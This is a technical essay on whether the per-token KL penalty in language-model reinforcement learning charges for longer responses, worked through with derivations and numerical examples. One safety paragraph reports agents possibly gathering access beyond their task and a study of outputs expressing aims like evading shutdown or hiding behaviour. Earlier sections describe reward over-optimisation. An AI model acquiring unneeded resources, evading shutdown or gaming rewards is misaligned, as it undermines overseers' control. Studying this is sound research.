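# Does the per-token KL penalty in language-model reinforcement learning charge for extra steps?

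## What the KL penalty is and why it might affect length

During reinforcement learning, developers of large language models subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is a sum with one term for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. A longer response has more terms but not necessarily a larger penalty, because a term can be zero or negative.

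### Writing as a series of actions

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number that scores the result, called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how a language model fits this scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, and the action is the next token. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here is the model in training.

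A response ends when the policy produces a stop token, which is one entry in its vocabulary. At every point in the text, the policy assigns some probability to stopping. In most reinforcement learning problems, the environment determines when an attempt is over, for instance when a game is lost or a step budget runs out. Here, as Yang and colleagues point out, the policy itself determines the length of a response, up to a cap that the developers choose. Small changes in the stopping probability can change that length considerably. For example, lowering the probability from 1% to 0.5% at every token doubles the average length from 100 tokens to 200.

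The reward usually comes only at the end of the response. In training on human preferences, it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of responses to predict which ones they prefer. In mathematics or programming, a checker can supply the reward instead, by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running tests. This is called training on verifiable rewards.

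### The log ratio and its average

The training code computes the penalty by comparing the policy with a second copy of the language model, called the reference model. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model from before reinforcement learning began, though it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier stage of reinforcement learning.

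For each token that the policy samples, the code looks up the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to it in that context. It divides the policy's probability by the reference's and takes the natural logarithm of the result, which is called the log ratio. If the policy gave a token probability 0.5 and the reference gave it 0.25, the log ratio is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be about −0.69. When the models agree, the log ratio is zero, even for a token that both give a one-in-a-million chance.

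A single log ratio can be positive or negative, but the average over the policy's own samples is never negative. This average is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, KL(policy || reference). If only two continuations are possible at some point in a text, and the policy gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% while the reference gives them 50% each, the log ratios are 0.47 and −0.92. The average under the policy is then 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Inverting the ratio and averaging over the reference's samples gives the KL in the opposite direction, which is about 0.22 nats in this example and has different effects on training.

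The basic objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \right]$$

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy π, y_t is the token at position t, and s_t is the state just before that token. T is the number of tokens in the response, including the stop token, r is the terminal reward, and π_ref is the reference policy. The penalty is a sum over tokens because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Adding up the per-token penalties therefore gives the same number as penalizing the whole response, although code can treat the two differently.

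The coefficient β converts nats into units of reward, so its size means little unless the scale of the reward is also known. One of the first systems to use the penalty on a language model had a β of 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, and its reward had a standard deviation of 1 across the reference model's outputs. If a summary's log ratios added up to 10 nats, the penalty therefore reduced its reward by 0.3 standard deviations.

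### Where the penalty came from

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues introduced that system in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), adapting the idea from earlier research on music generation and dialogue. They trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter model from OpenAI, to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They trained the reward model on people's choices of the best of four outputs.

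Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for several purposes. It kept some randomness in the policy and kept the policy within the range of text on which the reward model's scores were still valid. In the style tasks it also helped define the task, because people judged only the style, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings such as "easily easily easily". A programming error showed how limited this protection is. The bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, and the model learned to write sexually explicit text, which the labellers had been told to rate very low. The text was fluent but about as bad as the reward model could measure.

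Length hardly mattered in these experiments. The continuations were 24 tokens long. Summaries ran to at most 75 tokens, and any summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75 received a fixed score of −1. For the style tasks, an automatic controller adjusted β to keep the divergence near a target. The target for sentiment was 10 nats, or roughly 0.4 nats per token. Because the continuations had a fixed length, it made no difference whether the KL penalty was seen as a penalty on tokens or on departures from the reference.

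*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) kept the KL penalty but let the model end its own summaries. An attempt finished when the policy produced the stop token, and only the complete summary earned a reward. The trained models wrote longer summaries than before, and length accounted for part of their apparent quality. Correcting for length lowered the share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's summary to a human-written one by about five percentage points, to around 65% for the larger model. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. This makes it harder to infer the penalty's effect from average response lengths, since a reward that favours long answers can offset any shortening the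 penalty causes.

The same study showed the over-optimisation that the penalty was meant to prevent. As the researchers optimised the policy harder against the reward model, people at first liked the summaries more, then less, until higher reward-model scores went with lower human preference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites over-optimisation as the reason for applying a KL penalty at each token in InstructGPT, which extended the method from summaries to general instructions. Training used a β of 0.02 and allowed responses of up to 1,000 tokens, so the policy could vary its length far more than in 2019.

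Lambert reports that a KL penalty of this kind is still the most popular form of regularisation, and that most implementations of training on human feedback use it as of 2026. But Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a companion to the textbook, notes that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term, and that it is disappearing from recipes for models that use tools. A checker that compares answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, which removes much of the original reason for the penalty.

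### Why length is in question

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that, with no discounting and a single terminal reward, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens receives the same reward as a correct answer of 300. In the basic objective, only the KL penalty could make a late success worth less than an early one.

Discounting, the textbook way to penalize delay, multiplies a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step before the reward arrives. At a factor of 0.999 per token, a reward of 1 shrinks to about 0.37 after a thousand tokens. *ProCredit* (2026), a study of agents that work over many turns, calls this a "length tax" and proves that inserting a turn that changes nothing still multiplies all later rewards by the discount factor once more. In its experiments, discounting led models to use fewer turns but lowered accuracy, mostly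 on medium and hard tasks.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that under a milder discount, with a factor close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest chance of a correct answer and, among policies that tie on this, the fewest expected steps. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the factor to exactly 1, which removes this preference for fewer steps from the basic objective. Some developers add an explicit length penalty or give zero reward to answers above a length cutoff. If they do neither, the KL penalty is the only remaining term that might penalise extra steps.

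The KL penalty might limit response length in two ways. The simplest is that it penalizes every token. The form of the objective suggests this, since the sum grows by one term with each token. Alternatively, if the reference model writes short responses, the penalty might hold length down because long responses depart from the reference. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a study of machine translation, found that responses first became shorter and then tended to lengthen when the model was trained without the penalty, and concluded that the penalty constrains length. Either explanation could account for this result.

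On another view, the penalty falls only on tokens that the policy favours more than the reference model does, so extra length does not by itself increase it. Lambert describes the penalty in a similar way, as a punishment for putting probability where the reference would not. A page of routine algebra would then add almost nothing to the penalty if the reference would have written it in much the same way, while a single strange token could add a lot.

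The KL penalty may also do nothing in practice to discourage extra steps. Its coefficient may be so small that the penalty is negligible compared with the reward. A training recipe may have dropped the term, or the code may never count later penalties against the earlier decisions that led to them.

These views imply different penalties for the same text. Suppose a policy solves a problem and then writes 500 more tokens checking the result, and the reference model, given the same text up to that point, would have checked it in the same way. If the penalty grows with every token, those 500 tokens add substantially to it. If it grows only where the policy departs from the reference, they add almost nothing. If the coefficient is negligible, they add almost nothing even if the reference would have stopped at once. The answer may also differ between training set-ups, because the coefficient,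 the code and the reference all vary.

The answer matters for safety because an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, might take extra steps to gather information or obtain access that its task does not strictly require. If extra steps carry no penalty, training does not discourage this. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) notes that many accounts of large-scale risk grow more serious when misaligned agents acquire resources that people may need. Whether training encourages such behaviour is a separate question. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested successive versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, for outputs that expressed aims such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The rate rose from 25% after supervised training to 46% early in training on verifiable rewards, then fell to 12% by the end.

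## Working out what the exact objective charges for a longer response

The basic objective penalises departures from the reference and has no fixed penalty per token. The 500 extra tokens of checking in the example above therefore add no penalty if the reference would have continued the text in the same way. A few lines of algebra prove this for the objective as written, before training code estimates or approximates any part of it.

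### The penalty at each point in the text

In each state s_t (the prompt plus the text so far), the policy and the reference each give a probability to every possible next token, and these two distributions have a KL divergence of their own. The chain rule for KL divergence connects these small divergences to the penalty on the whole response:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

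The derivation starts from the expected sum of log ratios in the objective. If the text before a position is held fixed, the average log ratio over the tokens that the policy might write next is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Summing these divergences over all positions and averaging over the texts that the policy writes gives the right-hand side. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) builds its penalty from the same token-by-token divergence.

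Each divergence on the right is at least zero, and it is zero where the policy and the reference agree. Continuing a response therefore never lowers the expected penalty, and the amount it adds depends on how much the two models disagree at the added tokens. A policy that differs from the reference by 0.001 nats at each of 1,000 tokens has a total divergence of 1 nat. So does a policy that differs by 1 nat at a single token and matches the reference at 9,999 others. The penalty can grow steadily with length only if the disagreement continues, including disagreement about when to stop.

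All of this concerns averages. The log ratio of a single sampled token can still be negative, which lowers the response's running total. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) describes the same arithmetic in terms of prices. Before each step, a controller sets a price for every possible next state. It then pays the price of whichever state occurs, or collects money if that price is negative. The KL divergence is its expected payment.

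A negative total means that the policy has become less likely to write that response, so it does not indicate an error.

### The best policy and its total log ratio

The chain rule holds for any policy. A stronger result holds for the policy that maximises the objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

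The best policy's probability for each response is the reference's probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward over β, then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues stated this result in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved it in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022).

The proof is short. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective and cancelling the reference leaves

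$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is the policy's divergence from π* instead of from the reference, and it is zero only when the policy equals π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as the result of a Bayesian update in which the reference is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. Length can affect π* only through the reference or the reward.

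Taking the logarithm of π*/π_ref gives the total log ratio of any single response under the best policy:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \;=\; \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so two responses that earn the same reward have the same total log ratio, even if one has 300 tokens and the other 300,000. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) turns this equation into a training method that adjusts the policy until its log ratios fit the rewards minus a constant. The number of tokens does not appear in the equation.

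Training to the optimum therefore also preserves the reference's odds between two equally rewarded responses. If a particular short proof and a particular long one are both correct, and the reference is three times as likely to write the short one as the long one, the best policy is also three times as likely to write the short one.

A fixed penalty per token would change those odds. If it subtracted c units of reward for each token, the exponent in π* would be (r − cT)/β, and every extra token would multiply a response's odds by exp(−c/β), a factor the KL penalty does not contribute. With β at 0.5 and c at 0.001, an extra 1,000 tokens would cut the odds to about 14% of their previous value.

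This holds even though any particular long text has a tiny probability under the reference, because its probability under the policy is also a product of just as many numbers below 1, and the log ratio compares the two probabilities.

The result holds only if the reference is fixed and no other term shapes the policy, as Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*. A real network may also be unable to represent π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with nine correct three-token strings and a policy too simple to represent the best distribution over them. At a β of 0.1, the policy put 97% of its probability on one string, although all nine earned the same reward.

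### How the optimum changes response lengths

Adding up the best policy's probabilities over all responses of length n gives its distribution of lengths:

$$P^*(T = n) \;=\; P_{\text{ref}}(T = n)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid T = n\right]}{Z}$$

The best policy starts from the reference's own lengths and gives more weight to those at which the reference tends to earn high rewards. If the reward has no connection with length, the fraction equals 1 for every n, and the best policy writes responses of exactly the same lengths as the reference. If long responses succeed more often, the best policy writes more of them. The change in average length has a compact form:

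$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[T] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[T] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\left(T,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

Responses become longer on average if length and exponentiated reward have a positive covariance in the reference model's samples, and shorter if the covariance is negative.

Suppose the reference writes 500 tokens half the time and 2,000 tokens otherwise, for an average of 1,250. Its short responses are correct 20% of the time and its long ones 40%, and a correct answer earns 1. With β at 0.5, the best policy writes long responses 61% of the time, and its average length rises to about 1,414 tokens. As β shrinks towards zero, the long share approaches two thirds and the average approaches 1,500. Dymetman proves that in this limit the best policy becomes the "filtered model", which is the reference with its wrong answers removed. Its response lengths therefore have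 the same distribution as those of the reference's correct answers.

In this example, weakening the penalty lengthens responses because the penalty only keeps the policy close to the reference, which mostly produces short responses. The change in length is therefore not evidence that the objective penalizes each additional token. If short responses were more accurate, weakening the penalty would reduce the average length.

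*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this dependence has a drawback, because the KL penalty passes the reference's biases on to the trained model even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The paper discusses opinions and tastes, but its argument also applies to length. If the reference pads its answers, the trained model will inherit the padding unless the reward discourages it.

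### The value of an unfinished response

A price per step could still be hidden in the way the objective values a partly written response. The value of a state is the reward, minus the remaining penalty, that the best policy can expect from that point on. For a finished response it is simply the reward. One token earlier, the policy faces the same problem as before on a smaller scale, with the value of the next state in place of the reward. The solution has the same form:

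$$V(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{V(s_t, a)/\beta}$$

Here a is a possible next token, and V(s_t, a) is the value of the state after adding it. Applying the formula repeatedly, back from the end of the response, gives

$$V(s_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid s_t\right]$$

The expectation is over all the ways the reference might finish the text. *From r to Q* (2024) likewise derives the value as β times the logarithm of a normalising constant for the state. The formula has no discount factor and no subtraction for each remaining token, so a state 10 tokens from the end has the same value as one 10,000 tokens from the end if the reference's completions from both earn the same mix of rewards.

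If we insert an extra step that the reference would certainly take, the sum has one term, so the value is the same before and after the step. Discounting, by contrast, reduces the value of a later reward even when the extra step changes nothing, as *ProCredit* proved for inserted turns. If the reference would take the step only half the time, a policy that always takes it incurs a KL penalty of β log 2, or about 0.69β, whether the step is a word or a whole page.

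*TreeBoN* (2024), a study of tree search for text generation, gives the corresponding rule for single tokens. Under the best policy, β times a token's log ratio equals the change in value that the token brings about:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A token that improves the prospects of a high reward has a positive log ratio, and a mistake has a negative one. A line of routine algebra that doesn't change the prospects has a log ratio of zero. When the changes in value from each token are added along a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus the value at the start. This equals the total log ratio found above, multiplied by β.

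Zhang notes that when a model uses tools, this cancellation holds for each individual response only if the text so far fully determines what a tool returns. The chain rule holds without this condition, because the tool's output has the same probability whichever model is writing, so it cancels in the ratio.

Todorov worked out this mathematics in 2006 for control problems in general. Left alone, a system moves between states with certain probabilities. A controller can change those probabilities, but it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled behaviour. After an exponential transformation, the equation that links each state's value to the values of the states that can follow it becomes linear, which makes it much easier to solve.

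Todorov's cost for each step has two parts, the KL divergence and a cost q for being in the current state. The designer of the problem chooses q. The KL term alone would not have favoured short paths, so to make the controller find the shortest paths through a network, Todorov set q to a positive number in every state except the destination, large enough to outweigh the divergence.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives an example that separates the state cost from the KL cost. In a small network, every state except the goal has a state cost, q, of 1. From one state, all the available routes are equally good, so the best controller leaves the system's random movement unchanged. The KL cost is then zero, and the total cost equals the number of steps to the goal. From another state, only one direction is good, and steering that way adds a KL cost of 0.6. The basic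 objective for language models corresponds to a q of zero until the response ends. If q were zero in Todorov's network, the walk from the first state would have a total cost of zero.

### A fork between a short answer and a long one

A minimal case puts numbers on all this. At the start of its response, the reference chooses a short answer with probability 0.9 and a long one with probability 0.1. Only the long answer is correct, and it earns a reward of 1. The coefficient β is 0.5, so a correct answer's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.39, before normalising. Then

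$$Z = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 7.39 \approx 1.64, \qquad \pi^*(\text{long}) = \frac{0.739}{1.64} \approx 0.45$$

The best policy gives a long answer about 45% of the time. The total log ratio is 2 − log 1.64, or about 1.51 nats, for a long answer and −0.49 for a short one. If the policy follows the reference after the fork, the token at the fork accounts for all 1.51 nats, and every later token has a log ratio of zero. The total is therefore the same for a long answer of 100 tokens as for one of 10,000. Their averages per token, 0.015 and 0.00015 nats, differ only because the same total is divided by more tokens.

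A policy that always gave the long response would have a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats, all of it from the choice at the fork. At this β, its objective would be 1 − 0.5 × 2.3, or about −0.15, which is worse than the untrained reference's 0.10. The best policy scores about 0.25.

Dymetman derives general formulas for rewards of 0 or 1, in which the success rate and the divergence depend only on β and on the reference's own success rate. For a reference that succeeds 10% of the time, they give these values:

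| β | Share of long answers | Total log ratio of a long answer (nats) | KL divergence of the policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 1.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.23 | 90% | 2.19 | 1.74 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.30 | 2.30 |

As β falls, the divergence approaches a ceiling of log 10. In general the ceiling is −log A₁, where A₁ is the reference's success rate. The divergence can therefore be large on problems that the reference rarely solves. A success rate of one in a thousand gives a ceiling of 6.9 nats, again at any length.

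When a long answer is less certain to be correct, the log ratios are spread over more than one token. Suppose the long route leads to a correct answer only half the time under the reference. The fork contributes 1.16 nats. If the answer is correct, later tokens add 0.57, for a total of 1.72. If it is wrong, they subtract 1.43, for a total of −0.28. Short answers also total −0.28 because they receive the same zero reward as wrong long answers.

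Refreshing the reference changes the result without introducing a charge per token. If developers replace the reference with the trained policy and train to the optimum again, the odds of a long answer rise by another factor of e². In the original example, this raises the share of long answers from 45% to 86%. The second round penalises only departures from the new reference, so the policy can move a long way from the first reference through smaller moves in successive rounds.

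The example assumes that the reference's chance of a long answer is 0.1 for both lengths. A reference that might stop at any token could reach 10,000 tokens far less often than 100. The penalty would then be larger for long answers, because the reference would be less likely to write them.

### Choosing the longest of several samples

Best-of-n sampling offers an independent check, since it involves no training and no optimal policy. The software draws n responses from the reference, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. To find how far this departs from the reference, let v be the share of the reference's responses that score below a given response. For a single sample, v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, high values are more likely, with density n·v^(n−1). If no two responses tie, the divergence is

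$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1} \log\left(n v^{n-1}\right) dv \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true divergence never exceeds the value given by this formula, and derives tighter bounds for cases where individual responses have substantial probability. The formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 3.62 nats for n = 100. It does not include response length or the score.

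The score could even be the length itself. Suppose the reference has a constant chance of stopping at each token and writes 100 tokens on average. Keeping the longest of 10 samples raises the average to about 290 tokens, and the divergence is at most 1.40 nats. If the reference writes 10,000 tokens on average, the same procedure raises the average to about 29,000. This adds 19,000 tokens instead of 190, but the bound is still 1.40 nats. With a fixed penalty per token, the total penalty would be a hundred times as large in the second case.

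### Entropy bonuses and uniform references

The belief that every token has a cost may come from looking at half of the penalty. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) splits the KL term in each state into two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta H(\pi) \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\right]$$

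H is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, a measure of how random its choice is. The second part is never positive, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. Taken alone, it would penalize every uncertain token, and long responses would accumulate large penalties. The entropy term offsets it. If the reference's entropy in a state is 0.3 nats and the policy matches the reference, the second part averages −0.3 and the entropy term is +0.3, so the total is zero.

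Some developers use an entropy bonus without a reference, to keep the policy from becoming too predictable. This resembles a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) notes that KL control with uniform references becomes a maximum-entropy problem. The two approaches lead to the same policy when the number of steps is fixed. However, the uniform reference subtracts an extra β log V at every step, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This constant has no effect on a policy that must write exactly 24 tokens, but it has a large effect on a policy that can stop at any step.

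For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log V is about 10.8 nats. Fluent text has an entropy far below that, so a penalty towards the uniform reference would subtract roughly 10 nats per token. This is close to a fixed penalty on length, but it still depends on the policy disagreeing with the reference. A uniform reference would write gibberish, and a policy that also picked tokens uniformly at random would incur no penalty at any length.

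The entropy bonus alone instead favors longer responses. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with an entropy of 0.5 nats, gets a bonus of 500β. The number of possible responses also multiplies with every added token, so a policy that spreads its probability over as many of them as possible will mostly write responses near the maximum length. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy term to remove the reference's biases, but for natural language they had to restrict the term to responses that resemble real text.

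A claim about how "regularisation" affects length therefore needs to specify which term it means. KL to an ordinary reference, KL to a uniform reference and an entropy bonus all keep a policy somewhat random, but they treat an extra token differently.

### Responses that never end

The results for the best policy assume that responses end. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, explains that this assumption can fail because a model can give a tiny probability to each of a great many infinite texts, and the total can be large. Malladi adds that the normalising constant Z may not exist unless response length is bounded or the reward decays with length.

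With verifiable rewards, the normalizing constant Z is unlikely to be infinite. Dymetman shows that Z is finite whenever the reward has an upper limit and the reference model puts all its probability on finite responses. For a reward of 0 or 1, Z lies between 1 and e^(1/β).

Reward models are riskier because some of them produce scores that rise with length. Suppose the reference stops with a probability of 1% at each token and β is 0.02. If the reward rises by more than about 0.0002 per token, Z is infinite and no best policy exists. Making responses longer always improves the objective, because each extra token adds more reward than the KL penalty subtracts for continuing where the reference might have stopped.

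Todorov avoids the problem by assuming the system can reach an end state from anywhere, and Zhang avoids it by assuming responses have a bounded length. Real training has a length cap, which makes Z finite again. But when the reward rises well above the threshold, most of the best policy's responses end close to the cap.

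## Checking whether policy and reference disagree about when to stop

Extra tokens add to the expected penalty only where the policy and the reference assign different probabilities to the next token. These can include different probabilities that the response would already have ended, which make the expected penalty larger for longer responses. Differences at later tokens also penalize length, because a policy that stops now avoids them. Experiments on distillation, which trains one model to match another, help isolate these effects because they involve no task reward.

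### The cost of continuing past a likely ending

Suppose that at some point in a text the reference stops with probability h. The policy never stops there but chooses among the other tokens in the same proportions as the reference. Each of those tokens is then 1/(1 − h) times as likely under the policy as under the reference, so whichever one the policy samples has a log ratio of −log(1 − h). A policy that always stops there is penalized too, with a log ratio of −log h.

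| Reference's stopping probability | Cost of always continuing (nats) | Cost of always stopping (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 |

Continuing adds almost no penalty in the middle of a sentence, where h is close to 0, but a large one after a complete answer, where h may be close to 1. The right-hand column shows that the KL penalty also discourages responses that end too early, which a fixed penalty per token would not do.

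In the earlier example of a policy that writes 500 extra tokens checking its result, suppose the reference would have stopped after the answer with probability 0.99. The first token of the check then adds 4.6 nats to the KL, and the rest adds nothing if the reference would have continued the check in the same way. If the policy starts a second check at another point where the reference would stop with probability 0.99, that adds another 4.6 nats. The total therefore depends on how many times the policy continues where the reference would probably stop. At a β of 0.02, each time reduces the reward by about 0.09.

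Training usually shifts the stopping probability without taking it all the way to zero. If the policy stops with probability p and the two models otherwise agree, the divergence at that point is

$$p \log\frac{p}{h} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-h}$$

If the reference stops 99% of the time at a given point and the policy stops only half the time, the divergence at that point is 1.6 nats, about a third of what it would be if the policy never stopped there.

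Small shifts at every token can lengthen responses while adding little to the KL penalty. Lowering a constant stopping probability from 1% to 0.5% doubles the average length to 200 tokens, but the KL over the whole response is only 0.31 nats. The KL depends on the ratio of the new length to the old one, so doubling a reference average of 10,000 tokens also gives about 0.31 nats, although it adds a hundred times as many tokens. A tenfold increase gives about 6.7 nats in both cases.

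A real model's probability of stopping varies from token to token, so developers can't work out how extra length affects the KL penalty in their own training run from average length alone. They need to record the stopping probabilities of both the policy and the reference at each token of the policy's responses.

### How later disagreement favours an early stop

The future mismatch at a point in a text is the expected divergence from there until the response ends. It is zero once the response has ended, so a policy that stops early avoids all the divergence it would have accumulated by continuing.

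Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, calculate how strongly this saving acts on the stop token, which programmers often call the EOS (end-of-sequence) token. Their setting is distillation, but the same algebra applies to a KL penalty if the reference takes the teacher's place. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token and converts the logits into probabilities. To reduce the total divergence, the exact gradient multiplies the gradient of each sampled token's log-probability by the coefficient

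$$A^*_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)} \;-\; D(s_{t+1})$$

where D(s) is the future mismatch in state s. The first part compares the two models at the current token. The second part subtracts the mismatch that the token leads to. Many distillation programs use only the first part, which makes a "local" update, and some code for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty omits the second part too.

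The two updates therefore differ by −D(s_{t+1}) for each token. Raising the stop token's logit slightly increases the log-probability of stopping in proportion to 1 − p, and reduces the log-probability of every other token in proportion to p, where p is the current stopping probability. Averaging over the tokens that the policy might choose gives

$$\Delta_{\text{full}} - \Delta_{\text{local}} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[-D(s_t, a)\,(\mathbf{1}\{a = \text{stop}\} - p)\big] = p\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[D(s_t, a)\big] \;\geq\; 0$$

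Here Δ is the expected push on the stop token's logit, and D(s_t, a) is the future mismatch after choosing token a. The stop token's term is zero because nothing follows it. By Proposition 1 in the paper, the full gradient at any point in a text gives the stop token's logit an extra upward push equal to the stopping probability times the expected future mismatch.

Suppose the policy stops with probability 0.1, the reference stops with probability 0.05, and continuing leads to 5 nats of later mismatch. The expected later mismatch is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 nats. Multiplying this by the policy's stop probability of 0.1 gives an upward push of 0.45 on the stop logit, which the full gradient includes and the local update omits. The local update pushes the stop logit down by about 0.07, while the full gradient pushes it up by about 0.38. The full gradient therefore makes the policy more likely to stop,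 even though it already stops more often than the reference at this point.

The 5 nats could come from 5 tokens or 5,000, and a long continuation that matched the reference would produce no extra push. The push also weakens as the stopping probability falls. At a probability of 0.001, the same 5 nats add only 0.005, so this mechanism does little to help a policy that is already very unlikely to stop.

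Proposition 1 compares two updates and does not guarantee that stopping becomes more likely overall. Its proof assumes that the current policy generated the responses and that the code does not clip the updates.

This push towards stopping is consistent with the earlier result that the best policy has the same total log ratio for equally rewarded responses of any length. At the optimum, the pushes from the reward and from the local comparison exactly balance it. The best policy has future mismatch only where the mismatch raises the expected reward enough to outweigh the penalty. In the version of the earlier fork example where the long route leads to a correct answer half the time under the reference, the best policy raises that share to 88% after the fork. Its future mismatch is 0.33 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.16 at a β of 0.5, and the expected reward rises by 0.38.

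During training, the pushes need not balance. Noisy updates can move the policy away from the reference without earning reward, and longer responses usually contain more of this mismatch. Training can reduce it by moving the policy back toward the reference or by making responses shorter. The policy usually starts out identical to the reference, so the pressure to do either is zero at first and can grow only as the two models separate.

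### Distillation without a task reward

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses, and a teacher model, usually a larger one, assigns a probability to each token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is the basic objective with the reward set to zero and the teacher as the reference, so any systematic change in response length must come from the divergence signal or from how the code computes and applies it.

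*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, trained students of 120 million to 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 pairs of instructions and responses. Its basic method credited each token with the sum of all the log ratios from that token onwards, so an early token's credit also depended on later mismatch. The study found that this sum favoured short text and led students to produce empty responses.

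A student model can sometimes match its teacher more closely by always writing nothing, even if the teacher almost never does. A small student cannot copy a large teacher exactly. If the remaining mismatch averages 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a total divergence of 10 nats. If the teacher writes nothing once in 10,000 attempts, a student that always writes nothing has a divergence of 9.2 nats.

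Gu and colleagues replaced the sum over later tokens with an average:

$$R^{\text{norm}}_{t+1} = \frac{1}{T-t-1}\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid s_k)}{\pi(y_k \mid s_k)}$$

If the mismatch is a steady 0.1 nats per token, this average is about −0.1 whether 10 or 1,000 tokens remain, so stopping early no longer avoids a larger total penalty. However, training no longer follows the gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses.

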